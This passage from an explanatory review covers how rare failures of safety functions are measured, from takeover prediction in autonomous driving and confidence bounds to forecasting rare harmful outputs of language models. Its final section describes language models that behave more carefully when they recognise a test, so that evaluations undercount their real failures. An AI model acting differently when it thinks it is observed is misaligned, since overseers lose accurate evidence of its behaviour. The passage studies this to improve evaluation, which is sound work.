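Kuhn kept the ten seconds before each takeover and the same number of ten-second sequences from undisturbed driving, about 14 hours in all. Separate neural networks learned to distinguish the two kinds of sequence, with an accuracy of 78.8% using the car's motion, 79.6% using its planned path and 85.1% using its camera images. Combining the networks raised the accuracy to 89.1%. The combined predictor caught over 86% of takeovers seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on less than 15% of the undisturbed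 sequences. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) describes an earlier version without the planned paths, which was over 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with 20% false alarms.

These are real failures, and seven seconds is a useful warning. But half of the sequences in the data end in a takeover, far more than in ordinary driving. If a car needed one takeover an hour, that hour would contain 360 ten-second sequences, and a 15% false-alarm rate would give about 54 false alarms for each takeover.

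The undisturbed sequences may also have been too easy to recognise. Kuhn found that the car drove considerably faster in them, on average, than before takeovers. A predictor could therefore do fairly well by recognising slow, complicated streets, much as a predictor for coding agents can do well by recognising hard tasks. A stricter test would compare drives that ended in a takeover with drives through the same junction that didn't.

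The hardest problem is that a takeover doesn't always mean the car would have crashed, as Kuhn acknowledges. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), an analysis of reports on automated-car tests, found that test drivers had started more than 80% of takeovers, because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car enough. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) found similar reasons in interviews with Tesla users. One driver described pressing the accelerator during a left turn through a gap in traffic instead of waiting to see what the car would do.

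A predictor trained on takeovers therefore partly learns when people get nervous. Kuhn replies that a takeover still records, at no additional cost, an expert's judgement that the situation was unsafe and that the car had missed the problem. This makes takeovers good evidence for deciding when a car should warn its driver, but weaker evidence of how many crashes a safety function would prevent. Engineers could learn more by rebuilding the recorded scenes in a simulator and letting the car keep driving itself.

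More recent results from ordinary driving are less encouraging. *BATON* (2026) limits false alarms per hour and measures how many takeovers a predictor catches within that limit. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28%, with a typical warning of three seconds, the longest the test allowed. *BATON* also uses vehicle logs to recover the takeover predictions of openpilot, a driver-assistance system already in use. Those predictions also left most of the problem unsolved, although only five of the routes with these logs were in the test set. The results aren't directly comparable with Kuhn's because *BATON* uses different cars and warning times, but a limit on false alarms per hour is much closer to what a driver would experience.

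### How many tests are enough

Even a perfectly realistic test gives an uncertain answer if it contains few failures. O'Brien's clipped robot arm had seven collisions in 100,000 runs. If the expected number were 2.8, there would be a 2.5% chance of seven or more, and if it were 14.4, a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 3 to 14 collisions per 100,000 runs. Compared with the 5,470 collisions without the safety function, this is a reduction by a factor of between about 400 and 1,900.

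Srivastava's figures for trials without a failure follow from a general rule. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p ≈ 3 / n

Three million tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the team would need 4.7 million tests to support the same claim. Supporting the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would require three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

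The precision of an estimate of the share of failures that a safety function catches depends on the number of failures observed, so adding thousands of runs without failures would not improve it. FAME caught 29 of 31 silent failures, which is compatible with a true catch rate between 79% and 99%. In the pedestrian simulation of Guerin and colleagues, about four of eight accidents were prevented, which is compatible with a true prevention rate between 16% and 84%.

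Running the same cases with and without the function makes better use of a small test. In the invented example with 1,000 drives, the function prevented 15 collisions and caused three. The other drives had the same result either way, so they provide no evidence on whether the function reduces collisions. If the function made no difference on average, it would be as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur in less than 1% of tests. This is good evidence that the function helps, although 18 cases are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

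All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 2,212 images in the runway experiment show only 79 runways, with about 28 images per runway. If the detector fails because of the markings on a particular runway, it may fail on most images of that runway, and the test then provides little more evidence than 79 separate cases would.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A language model may answer millions of queries a day, so even a failure too rare to occur in testing can happen often in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such failures from near misses. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and use it as follows:

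1. Take a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions.
2. Estimate p for each query, from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by generating many answers.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line that relates ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries with a score at least that high.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

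Suppose the line gives p = 10⁻⁴ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻³ for the worst in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts the exponent by a quarter of its current size, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The forecast is therefore about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

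Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, explains why the line can be straight. For many distributions, the share of values above a high level falls in a regular way as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow a common pattern, the Gumbel distribution, and that the sample is large enough to show it.

The test used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and covered two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off.

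The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Small risks can also add up, even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

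Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. A smaller test looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts also assume that the queries a deployed model receives resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

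Researchers have since found more efficient ways to estimate small probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generate answers with an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones more often. They weight each answer by how much less likely the tested model is to give it. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the tested model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate is 0.01%. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, whereas 500 samples from the tested model would usually contain no harmful answers.

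In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They might first find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of answers, then search near those prompts for the most extreme tenth within that group. After three stages, a result that occurs in 30% of the remaining cases has an overall probability of 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution of word fragments, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates in actual use.

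Comparing such methods requires an error measure that works for very small probabilities. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million risk has a tiny absolute error, but it could lead a team to ignore a failure that happens every day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can weigh underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

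### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. This is reasonable for a pedestrian detector, but a language model may answer more carefully when it recognises a request as artificial. The test would then produce too few failures, or the wrong kinds, and a safety function calibrated on them might miss failures that occur with real users.

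OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using real conversations. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They use the frequency of undesirable answers as a forecast for the new model, then measure the same frequency in real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper, reports that this method avoids most of the cues that a model could use to recognize a test.

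According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from its use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. This is strong support for using the method to judge whether a new model is better or worse than the old one in some respect, but weaker support for using it to estimate an exact failure rate, since a forecast can get the direction right and still be far off.

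The method also has gaps. A different answer from the new model could lead a real user to write something else next, but the recorded conversation can't change. The paper also describes difficulties with agents that use many tools, since their actions can change the files and websites they later work with. Very rare failures may not appear even in a million conversations. By the 3/n rule, a million conversations without a failure support only a failure rate below about three in a million, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a billion queries.

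User conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them. It has examined whether public collections of chatbot conversations could be used instead. Without real conversations, an outside team testing a safety function usually has to rely on artificial requests, which a model is more likely to recognise as a test.
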